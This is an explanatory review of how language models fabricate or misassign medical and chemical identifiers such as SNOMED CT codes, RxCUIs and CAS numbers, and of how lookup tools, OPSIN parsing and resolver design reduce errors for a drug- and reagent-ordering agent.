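*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) on SNOMED CT. The models had to assign codes to phrases in 68 hospital discharge summaries containing about 24,000 labelled phrases. The labels covered disorders, procedures, findings and body parts, among other things, but excluded drugs and other substances. The results therefore show how models handle a large medical code list but don't directly measure how they handle drug codes.

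Without lookup, between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes didn't exist in the US edition of SNOMED CT, depending on the model and the setup. Counting each distinct code once gives a higher range, 19.5% to 55.0%, because the models repeated common real codes many times, while most invented codes appeared only once or a few times.

In one setup, the team marked the exact phrases and asked for a code for each. The middle column here is calculated from the other two:

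| Model | Code doesn't exist | Code exists but is wrong | Code is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 55.9% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 41.1% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 41.9% | 38.8% |

If software removed every invented code, only 35% to 52% of the remaining codes would be right. Marking the phrases didn't reduce fabrication, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented codes at their highest rates in this setup. This may be partly because the prompt required a code for every phrase. An agent's prompt should always let the model return no code.

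A check digit would have caught nearly all the invented codes. Born and colleagues give conflicting figures for this. In their analysis, they report that more than 99% had a wrong check digit in most setups, but in their conclusion they write that about a third of the erroneous codes break the format rules. Their tables support the higher figure. In one setup, 55.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's distinct codes didn't exist and 54.5% broke the rules, so almost every invented code could be detected without a database.

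Random numbers would pass the SNOMED CT check more often than the invented codes do, since about one in ten passes. This may be because many of the invented codes are near-copies of real ones, and a code with one wrong digit always fails.

Other wrong codes pass the check because they are, or once were, real. About 4% of the codes supplied without lookup had been retired. The models also mixed in codes from other countries' and private companies' editions. GPT-5.2 sometimes switched to LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests. For MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell, it gave the correct LOINC code in one place and the code for tumour size in another. An agent should therefore confirm which vocabulary a code belongs to and that the code is still active.

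### When lookup lowers accuracy

The team then added a lookup. The model listed the medical phrases in each summary, software found the five SNOMED CT names closest to each phrase by embedding, and the model chose among them. This nearly eliminated fabrication, with GPT-5.2 inventing no codes and the two Claude models inventing one each.

However, the three models were less accurate with lookup. Their F1 scores fell from 44–61% in the comparable setup without lookup to 19–23% with it. The F1 score combines the share of a model's codes that are right with the share of the expected codes that it finds.

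The design of the search probably explains much of the drop. It compared the wording in the summary with full official names, but doctors' notes are full of abbreviations that look nothing like them. It also kept only five candidates, so the model couldn't choose the right concept if it wasn't among them. The team set that limit without trying others.

The scoring was also strict. On a different measure, based on overlap with the labelled text, the lookup results rose from 12–15% to 41–45% when the team gave partial credit for concepts with similar meanings. Many of the wrong codes were evidently near misses. Near misses still matter for an agent that handles drugs, because confusing metoprolol tartrate with metoprolol succinate would be one.

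The accuracy figures are also subject to a conflict of interest. Most of the authors work only for Emtelligent, which sells a coding engine that was used to help label the test data. They acknowledge that this favours the engine, which scored 90%. The fabrication rates don't have this problem, because anyone can check whether a code exists in the SNOMED CT release.

Lookup worked much better in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025), which tested 33 models on 437 clinical phrases in Brazilian Portuguese. The models also received search results from ICPC-2, a coding system for primary care. Taking the first search result gave an F1 score of 80%, while the best model reached 87%. Most models returned valid codes in the right format.

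The task was easier in several ways. ICPC-2 has only about 1,300 codes, and the search index held over 73,000 phrases, including everyday terms and acronyms. The models saw at least ten results and could return an empty answer. Even so, adding a model didn't always improve accuracy. With ten results, GPT-4o scored 77%, slightly worse than always taking the first result.

### Why training doesn't fix the problem

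Developers could try to teach a model the identifiers through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, instead of giving it a lookup tool. In *From Memorization to Generalization*, Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 pairs of terms and identifiers from each of three vocabularies, then tested it on those pairs and on new ones.

Two of the vocabularies use arbitrary codes. In the Human Phenotype Ontology, which lists signs and symptoms of disease, tremor is HP:0001337 and ataxia is HP:0001251. The Gene Ontology, whose terms include parts of cells, uses similar codes. The third set paired protein names with gene symbols, which resemble the names they stand for, such as BRCA1 for "breast cancer 1".

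| Task | Llama 3.1 8B before training | After training | GPT-4o, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom to code | 0.4% | 0.6% | 8.8% |
| Cell part to code | 2.4% | 9.8% | 35.6% |
| Protein to gene symbol | 73.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |

The model memorised many of the codes for cell parts in its training set, but this hardly helped it with new name-code pairs. It improved noticeably on new pairs only for genes and proteins. The lack of improvement elsewhere makes sense, because knowing the code for tremor doesn't help predict the code for ataxia.

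Pericharla and colleagues also found that how reliably a model recalls a code depends on how often the code itself appears in print. Medical papers often name symptoms but rarely give their codes, so a model can describe tremor in detail and still fail to supply its code. The same probably holds for drugs and reagents. A model may give the correct CAS number for water, which appears on many web pages, but a false one for an obscure catalyst.

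CAS numbers, RxCUIs and UNIIs are arbitrary in this sense. An InChIKey is derived from the structure, but by a hash function that a model can't realistically compute without a tool. None of these studies tested whether models can write any of the four codes from memory, so their percentages don't transfer directly. The results are still a strong reason to use a lookup, because the conditions that made models fail on clinical codes also apply to chemical and drug codes.

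### Chemical names and structures

Systematic chemical names describe the molecule's structure. From the name 2-methylpropan-2-ol, a chemist can work out which atoms to draw and where to put them. Benchmarks usually test whether models can convert between such names and SMILES, a notation that writes a structure as a line of text. The SMILES for 2-methylpropan-2-ol is CC(C)(C)O.

An agent must convert a name to a structure to check what a user has asked for, and a structure to a name to name a molecule for the user. A mistake in either direction often gives a different molecule that could also exist, so the output doesn't look wrong.

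*What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (2023) found that early GPT models failed at basic name conversion and couldn't reliably count the carbon atoms in a SMILES string.

Models that reason at length before answering do better. For the ChemIQ benchmark in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) asked models to name 100 drug-like molecules from their SMILES. They accepted any name that the parser OPSIN could turn back into the right structure. GPT-4o named none correctly. OpenAI's o3-mini got 10% right with little reasoning and 29% with the most, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got between 35% and 44% at its highest settings.

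Many of the errors came from wrong position numbers in the name. o3-mini correctly numbered at least 80% of molecules with a single benzene or pyridine ring, but only about 20% of those with two fused rings, as in naphthalene. A wrong position number gives the name of a different isomer, which may be commercially available and may behave differently.

In *Chem-R* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro converted 33% of names to the right structure but only 1% of structures to the right name. The 1% looks inconsistent with its ChemIQ score, but the two studies used different molecules and marked answers differently. *Chem-R* required an exact match with one reference name, although a molecule can have several valid names. The paper's own model, also called Chem-R, has only 8 billion parameters but was trained specifically on chemistry. It converted 47% of names and 51% of structures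 correctly.

*SpecMol* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with specialised ones and with a rule-based parser on 100 test items in each direction. An answer counted as correct if its InChIKey matched that of the intended molecule.

| System | Type | Name to structure | Structure to name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPSIN | Rule-based parser | 98% | Not tested |
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | Chemistry model | 78% | 38% |
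| STOUT v1.0 | Translation model for chemical names | 59% | 30% |
| InternS1-235B | Science model | 51% | 39% |
| SpecMol-7B | Chemistry model | 45% | 29% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General model | 33% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | General model | 28% | 6% |
| o3-mini | General model | 18% | 1% |

OPSIN missed 2% of names, while GPT-5 missed 72%. OPSIN is also free, so an agent has little reason to convert systematic names itself.

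Scores from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. In this test, o3-mini named 1% of molecules correctly, compared with 10% to 29% in ChemIQ. Both teams accepted alternative names, so the gap must come from the molecules or the reasoning settings.

General models may well have improved on these figures since. ChemIQ showed a rise from zero to over 40% between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Systematic names follow rules that a model can apply step by step, but common names don't.

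Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta (2025), in *ChEmREF*, tested both kinds of name on 100 hazardous chemicals from the guidebook that US emergency crews carry. Their six models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Conversions among systematic names, formulas, SMILES and InChIs were right between 80% and 97% of the time. When the task involved a common name, a synonym or a UN number, the range was 49% to 68%. (A UN number is a four-digit code for dangerous goods in transport.)

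The higher range is far above the ChemIQ results, probably because many hazardous chemicals are small and well known and because the task included easy conversions, such as SMILES to formula. Skill with systematic notation didn't carry over to everyday names. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest of the six on the systematic conversions and lowest on the others.

Surana and colleagues also found that models were better at producing a common name than at starting from one. An agent that takes orders usually has to start from one, since people write "tert-butyl alcohol" or "rubbing alcohol" far more often than a systematic name. OPSIN's 98% doesn't cover common names either, because the test used systematic names, so the agent needs a database for them.

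### Which errors lookup removes

Lookup removes nearly all fabricated identifiers, and software can remove the rest. In the SNOMED CT test, each of the two Claude models wrote one code that didn't exist, even though it had a list to choose from. A program that compared answers with the list would have rejected both. Lookup also reduced retired codes from about 4% to under 1%.

Wrong-substance identifiers remain, but they arise differently. Without lookup, the model misremembers a code. With lookup, either the search fails to find the right record or the model picks the wrong one from the results. If the model must choose from the candidate set, then:

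chance of a right identifier = *r* × *s*

Here *r* is the chance that the set contains the right record, and *s* is the chance that the model picks that record when it is there. If both are 90%, the agent is right 81% of the time.

A designer needs to know whether the search or the model's choice from its results is less accurate, because the remedies differ. In de Almeida and colleagues' study, a perfect search would have added at most about four percentage points, so the best models lost more accuracy through their choices than through the search. In Mitchell-White and colleagues' test on the Nottingham drugs, the best search had an *r* of 79.8%, which was the upper limit for any model restricted to the list. Gemma 3 reached 89.9% because it could also suggest names from outside the list. An agent can use such a suggestion safely if it searches for the suggested name and takes the code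 from the record it finds.

Identifiers for the wrong form of a drug may be the hardest errors to reduce. A search for "metoprolol" returns both salts, and each is a plausible answer. Apart from the pharmacists' check of the Japanese drugs, none of these tests reported whether the system found the right strength and form, and none reported salts separately. A designer therefore can't tell from an overall score how often an agent would confuse the two salts.

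Lookup also makes the remaining errors harder to notice. When Ahn and colleagues turned off their tool, checking whether each code existed would have flagged five of the 48. With the tool on, the same check would have missed all 12 codes that the experts judged completely wrong, because every code in both tests was real.

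## Building the lookup step

A lookup helps only if the right record is among the candidates and its code reaches the order unchanged. Both conditions depend on ordinary software around the language model. This software searches for the name and limits what the model can do with the results.

*Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature via a multi-agent system* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example, ChemEAGLE, which turns the reaction diagrams in chemistry papers into database records. Chen, Leung and colleagues used it to build a database of 60,103 reactions without a chemist checking each one. ChemEAGLE doesn't order anything, but like an agent, it has to resolve reagent names unattended. It tries a hand-made list of abbreviations first, then PubChem, then OPSIN, and finally a language model. An agent can use most of the same parts, with stricter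 rules about when to stop.

### Finding and cleaning the mention

The resolver first needs the exact words that name a substance. ChemEAGLE finds them with a tagger, a small model that does only this job, and then uses a language model to correct the result. On 3,000 abstracts containing 25,351 mentions, the tagger alone had an F1 score of 87.6%, four general models used alone scored 91.3% to 94.4%, and the combination scored 95.7%.

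The tagger also sorts mentions into seven classes, which helps determine where the resolver looks. A systematic name can go to a parser and a common name to a database. A family name such as "organic azides" covers many substances, so the agent has to ask which one the user wants.

In many agents, the language model writes the search term itself. If a doctor asks for hydroxyzine and the model searches for "hydralazine", the resolver will return a valid record for the wrong drug. A program can catch this by checking that the search term appears word for word in the request. ChemEAGLE has a similar rule for reactions described in an article's text. The model must quote the passage it relied on, and a program discards the reaction if it can't find the quotation.

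Next, the resolver cleans the text. In one diagram, ChemEAGLE's text recognition turned "ethylene glycol/toluene" into "ethylene glycolltoluene", which no database would match. Typed text can contain stray spaces, several kinds of dash, and hyphens left over from line breaks.

Cleaning a name mustn't change its meaning. Converting everything to lower case, for example, makes Co (cobalt) and CO (carbon monoxide) identical. The resolver should keep the original text alongside the cleaned version. It should also move strengths, amounts and forms into separate fields instead of deleting them, because it may need them to choose among the candidates.

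### Parsing systematic names with OPSIN

OPSIN splits a systematic name into parts from its dictionary, checks that they fit together, and builds the molecule. For 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid, the parts work like this:

1. "Benzoic acid" gives a ring of six carbon atoms with an acid group on carbon 1.
2. "Acetyloxy" gives a small side group containing two carbon and two oxygen atoms.
3. The number 2 puts the side group on carbon 2, next to the acid group.

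OPSIN can write the resulting structure, aspirin, as a SMILES string or an InChIKey. A given version of OPSIN always produces the same structure from the same name. It also runs on a local computer, so it works when an online database is down. If part of a name fits no rule, OPSIN returns an error, and the agent can move on to another source.

OPSIN can still produce the wrong molecule from a wrong name. If someone types 3-acetyloxybenzoic acid instead of 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid (aspirin), OPSIN returns a valid but different molecule. "Dichlorobenzene" could mean any of three substances because it leaves out the position numbers. OPSIN can warn that a name looks ambiguous, and the resolver should pass that warning to the agent. OPSIN also has an option to ignore stereochemistry it can't interpret. An agent's designer should leave this option off, because some compounds, such as fumaric acid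 and maleic acid, differ only in stereochemistry.

### Searching databases for other names

For common names, brand names and company codes, the resolver queries a database. PubChem has a web interface that takes a name and returns the matching compounds, with their structures and synonyms. Many of the synonyms come from the companies and institutions that submit data, so a name can match an unexpected compound.

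ChemEAGLE accepts a PubChem result only after a strict synonym check. A simple version fetches the compound's synonyms and looks for the whole mention among them. For medicines, the resolver can query RxNorm in the same way and compare the mention with the returned concept's names.

The order of the sources matters because ChemEAGLE stops at the first one that gives an answer. It tries PubChem before OPSIN for reagents and solvents, but OPSIN before PubChem for the abbreviated groups that chemists write inside a drawn molecule, such as CO2Me. An agent that handles free text should probably send systematic names to OPSIN first and use PubChem for the rest, since OPSIN parses names by rules and isn't affected by a wrong synonym in a database.

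Chen and colleagues audited name resolution on 190 names that occur 1,724 times in their test data. They left out the hand-made list of abbreviations and the language model, so the audit covers only the automatic lookups.

| Result | Occurrences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Structure matches the reference | 1,509 | 87.5% |
| No structure found | 182 | 10.6% |
| Structure differs from the reference | 33 | 1.9% |

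In the last row, the team judged that the reference data were wrong and the lookups were right. So when the automatic lookups failed, they almost always returned no structure, which is safer than returning a wrong one. But the audit compared only the first block of each InChIKey, so a wrong stereoisomer would have counted as a match. The reference structures may also not be fully independent of the lookups, because the team used the same chain of lookups to resolve names when it compared its annotators' work.

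Most of the unresolved mentions came from 40 shorthand names, such as KOtBu for potassium *tert*-butoxide. ChemEAGLE's list of abbreviations covers these. A laboratory could build a similar list from its own protocols and have a chemist check each entry once.

### When no record matches

If every lookup fails, ChemEAGLE prompts a language model for a structure and accepts the answer if RDKit, a widely used chemistry toolkit, can parse it. The team tested this fallback with seven models on 41 of the hardest names. Each model got 29 to 33 right. RDKit would have rejected two to four answers per model but accepted six to nine that were valid structures for the wrong compound.

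This may be an acceptable risk in a large database, because few names reach the last resort. The team estimates that it adds errors to at most about 2.6% of the names. An agent placing an order should hold the order rather than use the last resort, because a structure that passes RDKit's check may still belong to a different substance.

Two other systems handle unresolved names more cautiously. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (Rao, Jalalypour and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoTPD, a dataset of 960 records on compounds that make cells destroy particular proteins. Of these records, 752 (78.3%) have a structure that RDKit can parse, though that doesn't confirm the structure is the right one. The other 208 keep the name from the source paper and have no structure, often because the paper showed it only in a drawing and the system reads only text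 and tables.

*ElectroChemLLM* (Mohanty, Nandigama and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that extracts data about battery fluids and similar mixtures. The system resolves names automatically but sends ambiguous or unresolved records to an expert. The team also used the data to train models that predict battery capacity, after removing every entry with an ingredient that had no validated structure.

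| System | How it resolves names | What happens to an unresolved name | What it records about the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemEAGLE | List of abbreviations, PubChem, then OPSIN | A language model suggests a structure | The page, the diagram and where the structure came from |
| AutoTPD | Adds chemical identifiers after extracting the data | The record keeps the name and has no structure | The paper |
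| ElectroChemLLM | Automated lookup and consistency checks | An expert reviews the record | The section, table or figure |

ChemEAGLE's sequence of lookups is a good starting point for an agent, but ElectroChemLLM handles unresolved names more safely. In an agent, the user or a specialist can fill the role of the expert in ElectroChemLLM's process.

The resolver should also record the source of each answer and the version of that source. RxNorm has dated releases, and a code that is active in one release may be retired in a later one. PubChem changes continually, so the lookup date is more useful there. If someone later questions an order, these details show whether the lookup, the model or a change in the database caused the problem.

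### When several records match

ToolUniverse, a library of scientific tools for AI agents, includes a short program that looks up drug names in RxNorm. Its published code does the following:

1. It sends the name to RxNorm and receives a list of matching RxCUIs.
2. It takes the first RxCUI as its main answer.
3. It fetches the generic names, brand names and synonyms for that RxCUI.
4. It returns the main answer and its names, along with the full list of RxCUIs.

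An agent that reads only the main answer won't notice that there were other matches. The full list doesn't help much either, because it contains numbers without names or term types. A safer version would fetch the name and term type of every match, and leave the main answer empty when there is more than one.

If the first search fails, the program removes words from the name and tries again. It deletes strengths such as "50 mg", dose forms such as "tablet", slow-release terms such as "ER", and the words "hydrochloride", "sulfate", "sodium" and "potassium". "Metoprolol succinate ER 50 mg tablet" becomes "metoprolol succinate", which no longer specifies the strength or the slow release. "Potassium chloride tablet" and "sodium chloride tablet" both become "chloride".

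The program also retries after a network failure, because the code treats every error as a failed search. Suppose an agent looks up "fluoxetine hydrochloride" and the first request times out. The program then searches for "fluoxetine" and may return the code for the ingredient, even though RxNorm has a code for the salt. ToolUniverse's output includes the shortened name whenever a retry succeeds, so an agent's software can detect the substitution and pause.

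A lookup that returns every match may still miss a plausible candidate. A search for "copper sulfate" may find only the anhydrous compound, because the record for the blue crystals has "pentahydrate" in its name. For a reagent, the resolver should run a second search for hydrates, salts and solutions of each match. For a medicine, it should look up the products that contain the ingredient.

### Pointing to a result instead of retyping it

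Once the resolver has a set of candidates, the model has to choose one. It is safer for the model to return a short label assigned to the candidate than to write out the identifier, because it might change a digit or substitute an identifier from memory. A program then uses the label to copy the identifier from the stored result.

ChemEAGLE does this with drawn molecules. Its recognition tools find each molecule in a diagram and convert it to a structure, and a program draws a numbered box around the molecule. The language model refers to the molecule by a label such as "m5", and a program retrieves the structure. In one part of the system, the program accepts anything other than a valid label only if it exactly matches a structure from the tools.

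With three language models, ChemEAGLE copied 97% to 98% of its reactants and products from a tool. Between 91% and 98% of the copied molecules were correct, compared with 70% to 82% of those the model wrote itself. Harder molecules may explain part of this gap, because the model is more likely to write a molecule itself when the tools have failed on it.

Chen and colleagues also compared ChemEAGLE with two general-purpose agents, Claude Code and Codex, which had the same chemistry tools but planned their own steps. The task was to read 424 reaction diagrams. A reaction counted as correct only if every reactant and product, and every reagent or catalyst drawn in the diagram, matched exactly. These are the F1 scores:

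| Language model | General-purpose agent | ChemEAGLE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47.7% (Claude Code) | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 37.1% (Codex) | 77.8% |

The general-purpose agents found most of the reactions (89% for Claude Code and 86% for Codex), but they wrote only 46% and 36% of those exactly right. Each copied fewer than 60% of its products and reactants from a tool. The agents had written or edited 71% to 79% of the products and reactants they got wrong.

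Copying doesn't explain the whole difference. ChemEAGLE also divides the work among specialised agents and has two more that check the results. Turning off those two lowered its best F1 score from 82.2% to 77.1%.

Copying also can't correct a tool's mistakes. When the general-purpose agents got a reagent, catalyst or other substance in the reaction conditions wrong, they had written the structure themselves in only 34% to 38% of cases. In the rest, they had copied either a wrong structure from a tool or a structure that didn't belong in that diagram.

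The model can also choose the wrong label. When the team removed the numbered boxes from the diagrams and gave the labels and positions as text, the share of molecules taken from the wrong reaction rose from 1.8% to 3.4%. An agent can reduce this risk by returning the candidate's name along with its label, so a program can check that they match.

An RxCUI is much shorter than most structure strings, so retyping one probably causes fewer errors than these results suggest. Still, copying it by program is easy to build and removes the risk. ChemEAGLE lowers its confidence score when a molecule doesn't match any tool output. An ordering tool should go further and reject any code that isn't in the stored lookup results.

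### Keeping the name with the code

If later steps receive only the code, which is more precise than the name, the model may be unable to use much of what it knows about the drug. In *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 896 drugs. They asked the same questions about each drug using its common name, its systematic name and its SMILES string. The table shows the range of scores across the models for two of the questions.

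| Identifier in the question | What does it treat? | Does it contain a benzene ring? |
|---|---|---|
| Common name | 22.5–43.5% | 57.9–76.7% |
| Systematic name | 0.1–9.5% | 60.8–93.2% |
| SMILES | 0.9–3.7% | 80.1–94.6% |

SMILES strings helped the models answer questions about a drug's structure, but the models could rarely use them to say what the drug treats, even when they could identify the molecule. One chemistry model correctly named 62 drugs from their SMILES strings. It correctly stated what 40.3% of them treat when the question used the drug's name, but only 3.2% when the question used the SMILES string. Across the six models tested, putting the common name next to the SMILES string recovered 92% to 99% of the lost accuracy.

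This matters for an agent that should notice when a blood-pressure drug doesn't treat a patient's itching. The drug tests didn't include InChIKeys or RxCUIs, which contain even less information about a drug than a SMILES string, but Saadi and Wang found a similar effect with registry codes for proteins, so the problem isn't limited to structure strings.

Pairing a name with the wrong code can also mislead a model. When the prompt combined one drug's SMILES string with another drug's name, the models usually followed the name. Asked to identify the molecule, they gave the mismatched name 60% to 87% of the time and the drug that matched the structure at most 1% of the time. But when asked about a benzene ring, they mostly answered based on the structure. An agent with a mismatched record could therefore combine facts about two drugs in one answer.

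Asking the model to check the match isn't reliable either. When five models had to say whether a name fitted a structure, they rejected the names of similar molecules only 17.5% to 43.1% of the time. The model that rejected the most wrong names also rejected about a third of the correct ones. When the models had to choose between the right name and a similar wrong one, they scored 56% to 74%, where guessing would give 50%.

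All of these models are much weaker than today's leading ones, which may do better. But a program can make the comparison exactly, so there is little reason to leave it to a model of any size. For a reagent, the program resolves the user's word again and compares the full InChIKey with the one in the record. For a medicine, it fetches the RxNorm name for the stored code and checks it against the request. The comparison has to start from the user's words, because the name that came with the code will match the code even when the lookup found the wrong drug.

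ChemEAGLE shows how such a comparison can catch an error. In one article, the structure the system built from a diagram had a methyl group on carbon 4, but the experimental section named the compound with the methyl group on carbon 5. The system parsed that name with OPSIN and kept the resulting structure, which agreed with Reaxys, a database compiled by experts.

### Tracing a drug and a reagent

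Suppose the doctor asks for hydroxyzine, 25 mg, one tablet at night. The resolver takes "hydroxyzine" as the search term and stores "25 mg" and "tablet" in separate fields. RxNorm returns the ingredient hydroxyzine, RxCUI 5553. An order needs a clinical drug, so the resolver fetches the 25 mg products and labels them:

- A: hydroxyzine hydrochloride 25 mg oral tablet
- B: hydroxyzine pamoate 25 mg oral capsule

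The doctor asked for a tablet, so the model returns "A" with the product's name. A program checks that the name belongs to label A and contains the word "hydroxyzine" from the request, then copies the RxCUI, 995258, into the record. If the resolver had deleted "tablet" as clutter, the agent would have had to guess between the two salts or ask an unnecessary question.

Suppose a chemist asks the agent to buy the KOtBu for a protocol that calls for "KOtBu (1.12 g, 10 mmol)". The laboratory's list of abbreviations gives the full name, potassium *tert*-butoxide. OPSIN builds the structure from the name, and a program confirms that the structure's InChIKey matches the one in PubChem. The PubChem record also gives the CAS number, 865-47-4.

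Suppliers sell potassium *tert*-butoxide as a solid and as a solution, and both may carry the same CAS number. The protocol lists 1.12 g and 0.010 mol, which works out to 112 g/mol. This matches the pure compound's molar mass of 112.21 g/mol, so the author meant the solid. A solution containing 0.010 mol would weigh much more.

The resolver stores an identity record for each substance:

| Field | Drug | Reagent |
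|---|---|---|
| Original text | hydroxyzine, 25 mg, one tablet at night | KOtBu (1.12 g, 10 mmol) |
| Search term | hydroxyzine | potassium *tert*-butoxide |
| Resolved name | hydroxyzine hydrochloride 25 mg oral tablet | potassium *tert*-butoxide, solid |
| Identifier | RxCUI 995258 | CAS 865-47-4 |
| Type or structure | Clinical drug | LPNYRYFBWFDTMA-UHFFFAOYSA-N |
| Other candidates | Hydroxyzine pamoate 25 mg oral capsule | Solution |
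| Reason for the choice | The doctor asked for a tablet | The mass and moles match the pure compound |
| Source | RxNorm, with release date | Abbreviation list and OPSIN, with versions; PubChem, with lookup date |
| Missing details | None | Purity |

The model passes the record's label to the ordering tool, which reads the identifier from the stored record. The hydroxyzine record is ready to show to the doctor. Neither the CAS number nor the protocol specifies a purity for the reagent, so the agent holds the order and asks the chemist which grade to buy.

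## Abbreviations, misspellings and names with several meanings

Some chemical and drug names don't have a single correct match in any database. Chemists use DMF for dimethylformamide, a common solvent, but a neurologist may use it for dimethyl fumarate, a drug for multiple sclerosis. TEA can stand for triethylamine, triethanolamine or the tetraethylammonium ion. A resolver may return every meaning of an ambiguous name or only one. If the writer has misspelt a name, the resolver may return nothing or a different substance.

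### Shorthand that readers misread

ISMP (2024) publishes a list of abbreviations that appear in its reports of harmful or potentially harmful medication errors. These are some of the entries for drug names:

| Written | What the writer meant | What the reader understood |
|---|---|---|
| AZT | Zidovudine, for HIV | Azithromycin, azathioprine or aztreonam |
| HCT | Hydrocortisone, a steroid | Hydrochlorothiazide, a water pill |
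| MS or MSO4 | Morphine sulfate | Magnesium sulfate |
| PTU | Propylthiouracil, for an overactive thyroid | Purinethol, a cancer drug |
| Levo | Levofloxacin, an antibiotic | Levophed, which raises blood pressure |
| TAC | Triamcinolone or tacrolimus | The other of these two, or one of two three-drug combinations |

Software that expands abbreviations can make the same mistakes. RxNorm's search uses a National Library of Medicine table that gives each short form a single meaning. "Prednis" becomes prednisolone, although prednisone starts with the same letters. "Amp" becomes ampule, although microbiologists use it for ampicillin and biochemists for adenosine monophosphate. "Gr" becomes gram, but ISMP lists it as an abbreviation for grain that people mistake for gram. A grain is about 65 mg, so reading it as a gram makes the dose about 15 times too large.

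### Brand names that change with place and time

In a 2006 advisory, the FDA compared US brand names with those in 28 other industrialised countries, using data from 2003. It found 18 foreign products with the same brand name as a US drug but a different active ingredient. Norpramin was an antidepressant in the US and an ulcer drug in Spain. Urex treated urinary infections in the US, but in Australia it was a water pill.

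Dilacor was a brand name for diltiazem in the US, digoxin in Serbia, verapamil in Brazil and barnidipine in Argentina. *Drug brand name may not have same ingredient in another country* describes an American who ran out of Dilacor XR in Serbia and was given digoxin, a heart drug that requires blood tests to keep the dose safe. He took an extra tablet each day because he felt his blood-pressure medicine wasn't working, and was hospitalized with life-threatening poisoning.

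An exact match on a brand name is therefore safe only if the database covers the country where the patient got the medicine. The FDA's list is too old to use as a lookup table, and the FDA said at the time that it was probably incomplete. An AI agent should record the country with the brand name and search that country's product register. If it doesn't know the country, it should ask for the active ingredient.

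A brand's ingredients can also change. Kaopectate, an American diarrhoea remedy, once contained kaolin and pectin but now contains bismuth subsalicylate, a relative of aspirin that some people need to avoid. A brand name in an old record refers to the product on sale at the time, so the agent needs the record's date to identify the ingredients. ISMP (2025) advises against letting anyone order by a discontinued brand name, such as Versed.

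### How often databases disagree about a name

*Ambiguity of non-systematic chemical identifiers within and between small-molecule databases* (Akhondi, Muresan and colleagues, 2015) measured how often one name is linked to several structures. In February 2013, the researchers took data from eight databases, including PubChem, ChemSpider and DrugBank. They collected brand names, generic names, research codes and CAS numbers, and removed systematic names with OPSIN and a second parser.

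They counted a name as ambiguous within a database if it belonged to more than one structure there. They counted it as ambiguous between two databases if the databases gave it different structures, or if it was ambiguous within either one.

| Comparison | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one database | 0.1% (DrugBank) | 2.5% | 15.2% (Human Metabolome Database) |
| Between two databases | 17.7% (PubChem and ChemSpider) | 40.3% | 60.2% (ChemSpider and the NCGC Pharmaceutical Collection) |

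The second row covers only names that both databases contain. Databases often draw one substance in different ways, so the row doesn't show that 40% of names refer to two different substances. When Akhondi and colleagues ignored stereochemistry, the median fell to 25.4%. Ignoring small fragments, such as the extra ion in a salt, lowered the original figure by a median of 4.9 percentage points.

Some of the most ambiguous names refer to classes of compounds. In the Human Metabolome Database, about 14,000 compounds had the name "triglyceride", and ChemSpider had 228 structures for "ester". An agent that receives a class name needs to ask which member the user wants.

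The percentages count each distinct name once, however often people use it, so they don't predict how many requests will be ambiguous. They are also more than a decade old, and ChemSpider began removing unchecked names after the team collected its data.

A single match in one database proves little. Akhondi and colleagues compared DrugBank with the part of ChemSpider that people had checked. The two disagreed on 45.2% of the names they shared, yet only 6.7% of those names were ambiguous within either database. An agent should therefore check an unfamiliar name or abbreviation in a second source. If the sources disagree, it should find out whether they list different substances or only draw the same one differently, because stopping at every disagreement would interrupt its work far too often.

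### How a tolerant search finds the wrong drug

The National Library of Medicine's *findRxcuiByString* describes several kinds of RxNorm search. An exact search ignores only capitalization. It can still return more than one concept because it covers all the vocabularies in RxNorm. A normalized search also ignores word order, punctuation and salts, and expands abbreviations using the table of short forms. An approximate search tolerates spelling errors as well.

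An exact search for a misspelt name usually finds nothing, so the agent can at least detect that it has no answer. *MixRx* (Surana, Saidock and Chacon, 2026) reports a small test in which a lookup table found none of the misspelt drug names by exact matching, and 20% when it accepted partial matches.

The approximate search nearly always returns a result. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Approximate Matching in the RxNorm API*, the search takes each word of five or more letters and adds similar words from RxNorm, with less weight than the original, even when the original is already in RxNorm. But if the request contains a correctly spelt ingredient or brand, every result must contain at least one such word, so a correctly spelt "hydroxyzine" shouldn't be matched to hydralazine.

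Misspelt names and foreign brands that RxNorm doesn't list lack that protection. The table applies the published rules to four cases. The first three are pairs from the FDA's list of 105 US brand names that closely resemble foreign ones. The fourth is a misspelling that resembles both hydroxyzine and hydralazine.

| Name in the request | What the user means | Exact search for a US drug | Similar US name |
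|---|---|---|---|
| Prazac | Prazosin, for high blood pressure (Denmark) | No match | Prozac, an antidepressant (one letter differs) |
| Fisamox | Amoxicillin, an antibiotic (Australia) | No match | Fosamax, for osteoporosis (two letters differ) |
| Dolantine | Pethidine, an opioid painkiller (Belgium, Switzerland) | No match | Dilantin, for seizures (one letter differs and one is missing) |
| Hydralyzine | Hydroxyzine, for itching | No match | Hydralazine, for high blood pressure (one letter differs) |

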